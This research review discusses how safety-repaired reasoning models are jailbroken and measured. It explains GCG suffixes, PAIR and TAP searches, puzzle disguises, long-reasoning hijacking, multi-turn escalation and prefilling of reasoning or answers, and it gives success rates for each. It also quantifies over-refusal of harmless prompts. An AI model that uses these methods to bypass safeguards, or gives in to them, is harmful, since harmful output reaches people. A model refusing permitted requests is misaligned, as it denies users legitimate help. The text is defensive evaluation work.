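Human and automated totals were closer in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), where people rated 136 of 300 responses from fine-tuned models unsafe and GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe. The two may still have disagreed on many more than 14 responses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

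Refusal phrases are the weakest evidence that a response is safe. *AdvChain* reports that the unrepaired 1.5B model had an attack success rate of 88.6% and a refusal rate of 34.9% on the same set of jailbreak prompts. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 23% of the responses counted as both refusals and successful attacks. Franco read some of the responses that his panel had unanimously confirmed as harmful. About a fifth of those he read opened with a refusal or a caution and then gave what the request had asked for.

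### Judging the reasoning or only the answer

A judge can assess the reasoning as well as the answer, or just the answer. Jiang and colleagues split the responses of the unrepaired R1 models and had Llama Guard assess each part separately. In percent of all responses:

| | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer both safe | 41.1 | 49.0 |
| Unsafe reasoning, safe answer | 22.4 | 8.1 |
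| Safe reasoning, unsafe answer | 1.7 | 6.5 |
| Both unsafe | 34.8 | 36.5 |

On StrongREJECT, judging only the answer gives an attack success rate of 36.5%. Counting a response as unsafe when either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe gives 58.9% for the same text. Judging only the answer makes sense if the operator hides the reasoning, but if users can see it, a dangerous explanation there does as much harm as one in the answer.

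### Why two groups get different scores for STAR-1

The *AdvChain* group also tested a 1.5B model trained on STAR-1 and reported an attack success rate of 29.5% on StrongREJECT. Wang and colleagues' safety rate of 93.3% corresponds to an attack success rate of 6.7%, so the two results differ by 23 points. The two protocols compare as follows, with attack success rates in percent at the bottom:

| | Wang and colleagues | *AdvChain* |
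|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 1,000 STAR-1 examples | 1,000 STAR-1 examples, trained anew |
| Requests | 313 | apparently 200 |
| Judge | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
| Text judged | the response, apparently with its reasoning | the final answer only |
| Unrepaired 1.5B model | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| After 1,000 SafeChain examples | 33.9 | 33.5 |
| After STAR-1 | 6.7 | 29.5 |

The figure of 200 is an inference from the AdvChain group's StrongREJECT results, nearly all of which are multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be with 200 requests. Using a subset could not have produced the gap, because the rate would have been 10.5% even if all 21 failures that Wang and colleagues recorded had been among those 200 requests.

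Judging different text should have pushed the results the other way, because a judge that ignores the reasoning normally finds fewer unsafe responses. Greedy decoding may have contributed if the AdvChain group sampled its responses at random, but its effect was probably small. Jiang and colleagues tried both methods on the unrepaired 1.5B model and got safety rates of 19.2% with greedy decoding and 24.7% with random sampling, although they used fewer requests for the second figure.

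In the bottom rows of the table, the two groups' scores are within four points of each other on the unrepaired model and almost identical on the model trained with SafeChain examples. If the tests were very different, these scores should differ too. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the STAR-1 models, which the two groups trained separately. The AdvChain group states that it used each method's default settings, but it trained its own models at ten times the learning rate Wang and colleagues used, and an unintended difference in settings or prompt format could have weakened the repair. Running both models through both tests would settle the question.

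Results for the 7B model support the same explanation. The AdvChain group measured a safety rate of 94.0% on StrongREJECT after STAR-1 training, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.0% and Tomar and colleagues measured 31.0%. All three groups used the same published data, so a "STAR-1" score describes one group's training run.

Retraining by a competing group does not always lower the score. Wang and colleagues trained the 7B model on the full SafeChain data and measured 64.9% on StrongREJECT, higher than the 53.4% SafeChain's creators reported.

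On jailbreak prompts sampled from WildJailbreak, Wang and colleagues found the unrepaired 1.5B and 7B models about equally safe, at 53.2% and 50.0%, but the AdvChain group found 24.6% and 74.0%. Comparisons between papers on this benchmark are therefore unreliable even for unrepaired models.

### How precise a score on 100 prompts can be

JBB-Behaviors has only 100 requests, and the repaired 1.5B model responded safely to 96 of them. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result, and a good method for scores near 100% is Wilson's. With p̂ as the observed rate, n as the number of prompts and z = 1.96, its limits are

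(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 96 safe responses out of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from 90.2% to 98.4%. For the repaired 32B model, which scored 99, it runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. Because the intervals overlap, the test is weak evidence that the larger model is safer. Even a perfect 100 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate as low as 96.3%, or about one unsafe response in 27.

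The score of 93.3% on StrongREJECT's 313 requests has a 95% confidence interval of 90.0% to 95.6%. The AdvChain group's result for its own STAR-1 model, 70.5%, has an interval of 63.8% to 76.4%, assuming 200 requests, so random variation in which requests were chosen does not explain the disagreement. Both intervals treat the requests as a random sample of everything the model might face, although they were hand-picked, and neither accounts for errors by the judge.

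### How refusing too much raises a safety score

A model that refuses every request has a safety rate of 100%, so a safety rate means little without a second test on harmless requests. The *AdvChain* group ran both kinds of test on 7B models, counting refusals by keyword. For harmless requests it used the safe questions in XSTest. These are its figures in percent, with the difference between the two columns added:

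| 7B model | Refused harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Refused harmless questions (XSTest) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 49.8 | 16.8 | 33.0 |
| SafeChain (1,000 examples) | 62.0 | 28.8 | 33.2 |
| UnsafeChain (1,000 examples) | 63.5 | 24.8 | 38.7 |
| STAR-1 | 95.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.5 | 66.4 | 31.1 |

RealSafe-R1 refused more harmful requests than the other models, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless questions. The gap between its two refusal rates is no larger than the unrepaired model's, so by this measure the training made it refuse more of both kinds of request without making it better at telling them apart. STAR-1 was better at telling them apart than the unrepaired model, but it refused 42% of the harmless questions. The gap is a rough measure because XSTest questions are harder to classify than most harmless requests.

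RealSafe-R1 had an attack success rate of 4.8% on the WildJailbreak prompts, one of the lowest in the AdvChain group's comparison, but it also refused 60.6% of harmless prompts from the same collection. Some of its resistance to jailbreaks probably comes from refusing prompts that resemble jailbreaks, whether or not they are harmful.

Over-refusal scores vary between research groups. On safe XSTest questions, the 7B RealSafe-R1 model scored 88.8% in its creators' tests, 66.4% in the AdvChain group's, and 36% in those of Zhang, Loye and colleagues, who used only part of the set. The AdvChain group tested the released model, so retraining does not explain why its figure is lower than the creators'. Much of the difference must come from what each group counted as a refusal and who judged it.

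Franco found the same confound with Anthropic's models. In a search attack called TAP, another model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the responses. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. But across his two main attacks, Fable 5 responded to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that did get a response, TAP's success rates were nearly equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%, so Fable 5's advantage under this attack came almost entirely from declining to respond. Declining does protect against jailbreaks, but it makes the model less useful if it declines harmless requests as readily.

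### Fixed and adaptive attacks on other models

Three studies from 2026 compare fixed prompts with attacks that adapt to the model. None tested a repaired R1 model, so they show how misleading fixed prompts can be in general, but not how the repaired models would do.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, studied prompt injection, where the user is honest but an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while it works. They tested seven defences on a small Qwen3 model, first with injections written in advance and then with attacks that revised their text after observing the outcome. Averaged over the strongest attack on each defence, the success rate rose from 21.7% with the prewritten injections to 41.8% with the adaptive attacks. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5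 points.

He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the more resource-intensive adaptive attacks on only 40, which they chose because they were vulnerable, so part of the gap between the static and adaptive results probably reflects the choice of cases. Still, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences with low static scores. The group's explanation, which applies well beyond prompt injection, is that training on a few hand-written attack templates teaches a model to recognise those templates.

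Franco's study of Anthropic's models covers jailbreaks proper, with 7,826 harmful requests. He tried six fixed disguises on every request, such as encoding the text or setting up a role-play. The panel of judges confirmed 80 successes in 46,956 attempts against Opus 4.8, or 0.17%, and 17 successes against Fable 5. Each disguise counts as a separate attempt, while a whole TAP search counts as one, which makes the fixed attacks look weaker than they are. Even if all 80 successes came from different requests, the fixed disguises would have worked on 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% for TAP.

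Against the newer Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording of each request, with no feedback from the model, succeeded 7.6% of the time, close to TAP's 8.8%. Tailoring the rewording to each request may matter as much as being able to revise it. More than half of TAP's successes against each Fable model came in the first of at most three rounds. If every round had the same small chance of success, each would account for about a third, so the early successes again show that attempts are not independent.

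Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, used prompt-improvement software to search for instructions that made four general models less safe. GPT-5.1 scored the danger of each response from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.09 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.05 to 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers optimised the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator normally writes, so their attacker had more control than an ordinary user.

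Its results also depend on a single judge, which both guided the search and measured its success. Such a search can exploit the judge's mistakes, and the group checked only 25 scored responses by hand. The rise from 0.09 to 0.79 is probably too large to come from judge errors alone, but its exact size is uncertain.

### What a sound test needs

- The test requests should be new, written after the training data was collected, and someone should check them against that data.
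- The tester should draw several responses to each request at the temperature people will actually use, and report the share of requests with at least one unsafe response as well as the average.
- Two or more judges should assess the reasoning and the answer separately. People should then label a random sample that includes responses the judges passed as safe, since labelling only flagged responses reveals false alarms but no missed harm.
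- The released version of the repaired model should go through the same test as the unrepaired model. If the tester has to retrain it, the result should first match the original group's score on the original test.
- Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, including harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak, should go to the same model and the same judges.
- The number of requests should suit the differences of interest. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% attack success rate from a 4% one, a tester needs about 420 requests for each model, four times as many as JBB-Behaviors contains.
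- At least one attacker should know how the repair works and adapt to the model under test. The report should state the number of attempts and the level of access, and show how the success rate grows with each further attempt, because a curve that is still rising when the attempts run out means that the final figure is too low.

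## Attacks that work through the prompt alone

Someone who uses a repaired model through a website can usually control only the prompt. To attack the model, they can disguise a request, for instance as part of a reasoning problem, or have a program search for a wording that works. Researchers have tried both on repaired R1 models, mostly on a small scale.

### What each search learns from the model

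GCG, PAIR and TAP are the automated searches that researchers run most often. They differ mainly in the feedback they use.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) leaves the harmful request x as it is and adds a suffix s, a string of tokens that often looks like gibberish. It changes the suffix bit by bit so that the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with some compliant opening t. In symbols, it looks for the suffix that minimises

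−log p(t | x, s).

GCG uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, but it adjusts the text instead of the weights. To choose its changes, it uses the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to changes in each token of the suffix. Only someone with the weights can compute the gradient. But the finished suffix is just text, so if an operator runs a public model such as RealSafe-R1, an attacker can develop the suffix on a downloaded copy and then type it into the operator's website.

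PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) needs only the target model's replies. A second language model rewords the request, then uses the reply and a judge's score to reword it again. The title of the paper that introduced PAIR refers to jailbreaking "in twenty queries." TAP, the search that Franco ran on Anthropic's models, follows several lines of rewording at once, and an evaluator model drops the unpromising ones. Both produce readable prompts like those a persistent person might write.

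Besides these three, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also lists random search, programs that evolve readable prompts over many generations, and attacks that manipulate how the model picks its tokens.

### Why long reasoning makes testing harder

With an ordinary chat model, GCG can calculate the probability of a compliant opening directly. With a reasoning model, the probability of a particular answer a depends on every chain of thought r that the model might write first:

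p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r).

A chain can be thousands of tokens long, so the sum has far too many terms to compute. Even backpropagating through a single long chain takes a great deal of computation.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, ran all three searches on repaired 7B models but took shortcuts in each. Their version of GCG targeted the first tokens after the prompt, to try to make the model start with a compliant answer instead of its reasoning. For PAIR and TAP, they passed on only the final answer from each reply, because full chains of thought can be too long for the attacking model to process or can distract it, and they make TAP's evaluator slower and less accurate.

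The GCG shortcut changes the test to measure whether a suffix can make the model skip its reasoning. The search doesn't optimize the suffix to influence the reasoning itself, so a model that reliably reasons first could pass even if its reasoning is easy to mislead.

The shortcut for PAIR and TAP takes useful information away from the attacker. A STAR-1 model's reasoning often includes the rule that applies and why the request falls under it, which would help an attacker word the next attempt. The attacker can read this reasoning if the operator displays it. Judging only the answer also misses harmful details in the chain of thought, which Jiang and colleagues often found before safe answers.

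### STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 under search

Liu and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from AdvBench, a list of openly harmful instructions, and ran each search on them. The first three columns of numbers give the resulting safety rates. The next gives the safety rate on 250 fixed WildJailbreak prompts, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts that the model did not fully answer, averaged over three lists of 100. All figures are percentages for 7B models.

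| Model | PAIR | GCG | TAP | Fixed jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1 | 94 | 89 | 98 | 97.6 | 69.0 |
| STAR-1 | 84 | 84 | 92 | 87.2 | 35.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 70 | 92 | 86 | 84.8 | 48.7 |

"Plain fine-tuning" is the group's own comparison model. The group apparently trained it on the same 1,000 harmful requests as STAR-1, but in batches of 8 instead of 128, or roughly 600 weight updates instead of 40. If so, the 14-point gap between the two models under PAIR is another sign that the result of a repair depends heavily on the training run.

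With 100 requests, the 95% confidence intervals for the scores under PAIR are 75.6% to 89.9% for STAR-1 and 87.5% to 97.2% for RealSafe-R1. RealSafe-R1 is probably the more resistant of the two. The spread in scores under GCG, from 84% to 92%, could be due to chance.

RealSafe-R1 has the lead, but it failed to answer 69% of the harmless prompts, about twice STAR-1's share. This over-refusal probably accounts for some of its resistance, as it did on WildJailbreak, but it doesn't always make a model harder to jailbreak. The plain fine-tuned model refused more harmless prompts than STAR-1 did, yet PAIR succeeded against it almost twice as often.

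The group did not run the searches on the unrepaired model, so the table cannot show how much the repair helped against them. It does allow a rough comparison with fixed prompts. STAR-1 responded safely to 99.7% of the group's StrongREJECT prompts, most of which are also openly harmful. They included versions reworded with PAIR and with a persuasion method. If the group prepared those rewordings once and reused them on every model, the 84% in the table shows what happens when PAIR responds to the model's own refusals. This reading is only plausible, because the group does not say how it prepared the rewordings and the two tests use different requests.

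### Why these are not worst-case figures

The figures from Liu and colleagues' GCG test are better understood as upper limits on how safe the models are than as measures of "worst-case robustness", which they present the test as a way to assess. Any successful attack they missed would lower the figures.

The paper's description of the attacks doesn't give their search budgets (the number of rounds, branches or optimisation steps). The budgets may have been modest, because TAP explores more widely than PAIR but succeeded less often on five of the six models tested. This could happen if TAP stopped early or if its evaluator dropped useful rewordings.

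The paper also averages the scores for the three attacks, which gives STAR-1 86.7%. A real attacker would try all three and stop at the first success, so a worst-case score has to count a request as failed if any of them worked. The paper does not report this score, but its limits can be worked out from the table. The worst-case failure rate is at least that of the most successful attack, and equals it if the other two succeeded only on requests that attack also broke. It is at most the sum of the three attacks' failure rates, and reaches that sum only if no two succeeded on the same request.

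| Model | Failure rate, averaged over the attacks | Requests broken by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1 | 6.3% | 11% to 19% |
| STAR-1 | 13.3% | 16% to 40% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 17.3% | 30% to 52% |

The judge adds more uncertainty. The group apparently used Llama Guard here, as in its other safety tests, and compared it with human labels on 150 sampled responses. The two agreed on 77.3% of responses from the unrepaired model. On responses from the group's own repaired model, they agreed 98.7% of the time, and both put the safety rate at 99.3%. These percentages are possible only if Llama Guard and the human each marked one response unsafe and chose different ones. A sample with so few unsafe responses shows almost nothing about how many Llama Guard would miss.

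### PAIR before and after safety training

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) has the before-and-after comparison missing for STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, but for different models. The researchers trained two ordinary assistants, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on safety reasoning from distilled R1 models. With up to eight rounds of PAIR on part of AdvBench, the attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% on the Qwen model and from 88% to 68% on the Llama model.

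All the reported rates are even numbers, which would fit a test of 50 requests. In that case, the 18% would be nine successes, with a confidence interval from about 10% to 31%. This rate is close to the 16% that PAIR achieved against STAR-1 at the same model size. Safety reasoning seems to make rewording attacks much less successful at this size without stopping them. It seems to help a very small model far less.

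*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) is one of the few papers to attack safety-trained R1 models directly. It tests the distilled 1.5B and 8B models and three Qwen3 models on 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench. The paper's training method uses the model itself as the teacher. Of the attacks tested, PAIR was the hardest to defend against.

The method made all three Qwen3 models more resistant to jailbreak templates written by people. On the distilled R1 models, the templates' average success rate rose at both sizes, but the share of behaviours that at least one attempt elicited fell for the 1.5B model.

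Training can raise the average success rate of attempts while lowering the share of behaviours broken within ten attempts. As an invented example, suppose that every attempt on every behaviour succeeds 10% of the time before training. Afterwards, a fifth of the behaviours succeed 60% of the time and the rest never do. The average rises from 10% to 12%, but the share of behaviours broken within ten independent attempts falls from 65% to about 20%. An attacker who wants help with one particular crime cares whether that request can succeed at all, while one who will take any harmful output cares more about the average.

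### Jailbreaks prepared in advance

Testing a repaired model takes less effort with jailbreaks that have already worked on other models. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (*SafeKey*, 2025) did this with distilled models of three sizes. They fine-tuned each model on STAR-1's 1,000 harmful examples and 915 harmless ones. They also trained a second version of each with extra objectives, called SafeKey, intended to strengthen the point early in the reasoning where the model first recognises a harmful request.

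GPT-4o rated each response, including the reasoning, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the group counted only a 5 as harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT (313) | WildJailbreak (250) | Multi-turn conversations (143) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | none | 37.4 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| | STAR-1 data | 2.9 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| | SafeKey | 0.3 | 22.4 | 37.8 |
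| Llama 8B | none | 26.5 | 72.8 | 42.7 |
| | STAR-1 data | 0.6 | 27.6 | 48.3 |
| | SafeKey | 0.0 | 18.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen 14B | none | 13.7 | 56.4 | 37.1 |
| | STAR-1 data | 0.0 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| | SafeKey | 0.0 | 10.8 | 30.8 |

Training on the STAR-1 data almost eliminated harmful responses to plain requests and cut them by 40% to 63% on the WildJailbreak prompts. It did not help against the multi-turn conversations. The 7B and 8B models responded harmfully in four and eight more conversations out of 143, which could be chance, but a test of this size would have detected a benefit like the one on WildJailbreak.

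Some of the test conversations use Crescendo, an attack that starts harmlessly and escalates over several messages, and had originally targeted Llama 3 8B. The group made the others with X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a conversation together. They ran it against the unrepaired distilled 8B model and kept only the successful attacks. This should favour the repaired 8B model in the comparison, because those conversations had already worked on the unrepaired version. The repaired model still produced slightly more harmful responses than the unrepaired one. STAR-1's training examples are all single requests, so its refusals may not carry over to a request that takes shape over several messages.

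SafeKey lowered the multi-turn rate by six to eight points compared with training on the STAR-1 data alone, and by three to six points compared with the unrepaired models. It roughly halved the rate on WildJailbreak for two of the three model sizes. However, the models also refused more harmless questions. On XSTest, where a higher score means more questions answered, the unrepaired 7B model scored 94.4%, compared with 77.2% after training on the STAR-1 data and 70.4% with SafeKey.

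None of these jailbreaks was adapted to the repaired models, so the rates probably understate what a determined attacker would achieve. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) tested other models and found that attacking each one directly with PAIR, TAP and GCG generally succeeded more often than using a fixed set of adversarial prompts that others had generated by attacking various open models.

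The choice of judge changes how large the weakness appears. Wang and colleagues, using Llama Guard, found unsafe responses to 12.4% of WildJailbreak prompts for their STAR-1 7B model, while the SafeKey group found 42.0% after training on nearly the same data. Some of the difference probably comes from the training, since the SafeKey group used ten epochs instead of five and added the harmless examples. But the two groups also disagree about the unrepaired 7B model, which involves no training by either of them:

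| Unrepaired 7B model | Llama Guard (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o (SafeKey) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses on StrongREJECT | 63.9% | 37.4% |
| Harmful responses on WildJailbreak | 50.0% | 70.0% |

Llama Guard found more harm than GPT-4o in the responses to plain requests and less in the responses to jailbreaks. The SafeKey group compared both judges with human labels on 50 WildJailbreak responses, 19 of which people rated harmful. GPT-4o caught 17 of the 19 and Llama Guard 3 caught 13. The sample is small, but it suggests that published Llama Guard scores may make repaired models look safer against jailbreaks than they are. If Llama Guard also missed a third of the successful attacks in the searches by Liu and colleagues and raised no false alarms, STAR-1's failure rate under PAIR would be about 24% instead of 16%.

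### Requests hidden inside a reasoning problem

The other family of prompt attacks disguises the harmful request. In *HAUNTATTACK*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) place the request inside an ordinary reasoning question, as one of the facts needed to answer it. They built six versions of the attack from different kinds of question, including commonsense puzzles, detective stories and school mathematics, and combined them with the 520 instructions in AdvBench. DeepSeek-V3 rated the danger of each response from 0 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

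Averaged over the six versions, the attack succeeded 59.2% of the time on the unrepaired 1.5B model, 72.6% on the 7B and 77.8% on the 8B. An older role-play attack, DeepInception, did better on all three, with rates between 89.8% and 93.4%. The new attack stood out only after the repair. On the RealSafe-R1 version of the 8B model, DeepInception fell from 91.6% to 0.0%, and an attack based on automatically varied templates fell from 24.7% to 0.0%. HauntAttack still worked some of the time. Ma and colleagues give figures for two of its versions, in percent:

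| Version of HauntAttack | Model | Before repair | After repair | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective stories | Llama 8B | 81.5 | 44.3 | 46 |
| Commonsense questions | Llama 8B | 90.4 | 10.6 | 88 |
| Detective stories | Qwen 7B | 82.1 | 14.7 | 82 |
| Commonsense questions | Qwen 7B | 82.3 | 31.4 | 62 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that their attack "remains substantially effective" and reveals a structural blind spot in current safety training. The quoted claim fits the detective-story version on the 8B model, which still succeeds almost half the time, but not the other version, whose success rate on the same model fell from 90.4% to 10.6%. Averaged over the four rows, the repair removed about 70% of the attack's successes.

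The detective version works much better on the 8B model, while the commonsense version works better on the 7B. A structural blind spot should also look roughly the same across models, so this looks more like a repair that generalises unevenly, with different disguises getting past it on different models.

An attacker can exploit this unevenness by trying several disguises. An attacker who tried both versions in the table would succeed on 44.3% to 54.9% of requests to the 8B model and 31.4% to 46.1% of requests to the 7B, depending on how much the successes overlap. On the unrepaired models, using all six versions raised the success rate to between 98.5% and 99.7%. The paper does not give this figure for the repaired models.

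The group also suggests that stronger reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. The evidence comes from only four models, from the distilled 1.5B to the full DeepSeek-R1, and they don't consistently fit the pattern. The 7B model scores above the 8B on all three of the paper's reasoning tests, yet the attack succeeds less often against the 7B. A more capable model may also give more detailed answers, which a judge scoring danger from 0 to 10 would tend to rate higher.

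More informative are the group's results on ordinary assistants, which do not write long chains of thought before answering. The figures are attack success rates in percent, next to the two repaired models:

| Model | Detective stories | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1 8B | 44.3 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B assistant | 64.6 | 79.4 |
| RealSafe-R1 7B | 14.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B assistant | 85.0 | 81.9 |
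| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 80.8 |

The attack works well on these assistants, so it can't depend on a long chain of thought. It more likely works because a harmful request inside a puzzle doesn't look much like a harmful request, as Ma and colleagues also suggest about these models.

The repaired R1 models resisted the attack better than all three assistants. This may be partly because RealSafe-R1's training data contained 5,000 jailbreak prompts. Ma and colleagues state that these prompts included none of the older attacks they compared, but some may have been similar in style. Role-play is a common kind of jailbreak, so the training data may have included it, which could be why DeepInception failed completely.

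The repaired models may also owe some of their resistance to over-refusal. Ma and colleagues do not report giving them the same reasoning questions with harmless content. Without that control, it is impossible to tell whether a model refused because it found the hidden request or because the prompt was unusual and contained an alarming word. The researchers also did not assess how usable the harmful responses were, so a score of 6 could mean anything from a vague description to working instructions.

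### Long harmless reasoning before the request

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking keeps the model busy with a difficult but harmless puzzle before it gets to the harmful request. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, combined this disguise with a search. A second model writes the prompt and revises it after each attempt, with feedback on whether the target refused and how long it reasoned. They attacked four commercial models from 2025 with 100 HarmBench requests and also ran three earlier attacks designed for reasoning models. These are the success rates in percent:

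| Model | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | Best of the three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 69 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 94 | 65 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100 | 66 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94 | 22 |

The researchers ran the earlier attacks themselves using the published settings, and more tuning might have made those attacks more successful. That wouldn't change the main finding that four companies' models complied with nearly every request under the new attack. It also succeeded on every request against DeepSeek-R1 and three other Chinese reasoning models.

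The attack succeeded less often against OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with success rates of 72% at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. Each figure comes from 50 requests, so they differ by only two to four responses and show no trend. The researchers note that the setting does not fix how long the model reasons, so these results cannot show whether longer reasoning makes the attack easier.

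Zhao and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model, and varied the length of its reasoning. It complied with 27% when they cut the reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt asked for extended step-by-step reasoning. They attribute the increase to "refusal dilution", in which the model's internal refusal signal weakens as harmless text accumulates. The prompt for extended reasoning may also have encouraged compliance in other ways, since it asked the model to work through the request in detail.

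The attack was not tested on any repaired R1 model. The result for the original DeepSeek-R1 makes it likely that the distilled models are vulnerable before repair, but it does not show whether they are still vulnerable afterward.

There are two reasons to expect the repair to fail. Examples like those that Zhang, Loye and colleagues tested train a model to refuse early in a short chain of thought, but not after thousands of tokens of unrelated puzzle-solving. The commercial models also failed almost completely, though they had presumably gone through more safety training than 1,000 examples.

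RealSafe-R1 resisted HauntAttack's disguise better than GPT-4o did, which is a reason for caution about that argument. A model that refuses as readily as RealSafe-R1 might notice the harmful request in the prompt and refuse before it starts the puzzle. A fair test would also need puzzles that end in a harmless request, to show whether the model still answers them. Each attempt can involve more than five minutes of reasoning on a large commercial model, but a 7B model is much cheaper to run, so cost is unlikely to prevent such a test.

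## Attacks that write part of the model's reasoning

HauntAttack and Chain-of-Thought Hijacking try to steer the model's reasoning through the request alone. Other attacks write part of the reasoning. In the main test on repaired R1 models, a 7B model trained on STAR-1 gave harmful answers to 54.67% of requests when the beginning of its reasoning was forged. The same paper reports an attack success rate of 6% to 8% for this model on two lists of plain harmful requests.

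An attacker who controls the output can prefill the model's reasoning, its final answer or both. An attacker who controls only the prompt cannot prefill either, but can write text in the user's message that reads like the model's own reasoning.

### Why a model continues from planted text

Since a model keeps no record of who wrote the text before it, it continues from planted text as it would from its own. Suppose an attacker writes the opening r̂ of the chain of thought for a request x. The probability of an answer a is then

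p(a | x, r̂) = Σ p(r′ | x, r̂) · p(a | x, r̂, r′),

where the sum runs over every way r′ of continuing the reasoning. Left to itself, a repaired model would seldom write an opening like r̂, because its safety training made such openings improbable. Once the attacker has written r̂, that improbability no longer protects anyone. The outcome depends on what the model does after r̂, which STAR-1's examples do not cover.

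*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) points to a related gap. The harmful text in safety data is in the user's message, so the model learns to look for harm there and is not trained to question its own earlier output.

The group also measured how much the position of the inserted reasoning matters. A language model wrote a short piece of reasoning toward fulfilling each harmful request, and the group gave this text to 32 open models either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the response. At the end of the message, the text raised the average attack success rate by 2.8 points when the models reasoned before answering and by 5.0 points when they answered directly. At the start of the response, it raised the rate by 34.6 and 41.4 points, respectively.

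The distilled R1 models were one of the three most vulnerable families out of 13. The results for an 8B model that DeepSeek distilled in May 2025 separate harm in the reasoning from harm in the answer. These are the percentages that the judge marked unsafe on SorryBench, a list of harmful requests that includes many jailbreaks:

| Position of the planted text | Reasoning | Answer | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
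| End of the user's message | 3.7 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Start of the response | 29.7 | 22.5 | 37.3 |

The judge was Qwen3Guard. The group notes that it sometimes flags reasoning that only discusses a harmful request before refusing it, so the threefold rise in unsafe answers is stronger evidence than the eightfold rise in unsafe reasoning.

### Planted reasoning and planted answers

Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, separated the effect of planted reasoning from that of a planted answer. They sent 100 AdvBench requests to each of three hosted models and varied what they wrote on the model's behalf. The opening of the answer was either a general phrase of agreement or one that named the request. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

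| Text written by the attacker | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General opening | 78 | 19 | 1 |
| Specific opening | 83 | 56 | 1 |
| Reasoning and general opening | 99 | 65 | 1 |
| Reasoning and specific opening | 97 | 76 | 0 |

Planted reasoning had no visible effect alone, but it more than tripled DeepSeek's attack success rate when a general opening to the answer followed it. The researchers' explanation is that their reasoning text ended with a complete sentence, after which many continuations are likely, including a refusal, whereas an answer that breaks off mid-sentence has far fewer likely continuations. This fits the results, but they did not measure the probabilities of the continuations.

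Only DeepSeek's interface has a separate reasoning field that the user can fill in. For the other two models, the researchers put imitation reasoning at the start of the answer. The evidence that planted reasoning does nothing on its own in the real reasoning channel therefore comes from one model. DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged all the responses, including its own. One of the researchers relabelled 100 of them by hand and agreed with its judgment on 92.

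Claude Haiku 4.5 stands out because it still refused after its interface accepted the planted text. In its worst result, 8% of responses began to comply and then stopped. So prefilling can fail against a model that has learned to resist it, and Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefilling among the things it evaluates.

Open-weight models do worse. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 of them, including the distilled R1 models, on 179 requests that mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried 115 prefilled openings on each request, five in each of 23 styles, and also sent each request 115 times without an opening for comparison. They counted an attempt as successful only when two automatic judges agreed that the response gave strong practical help.

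Without prefilling, the May 2025 version of the full DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests. With all 115 prefilled openings, the rate came close to 100% for nearly every large recent model. The distilled R1 models also failed often without prefilling, and prefilling made them fail more often. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family.

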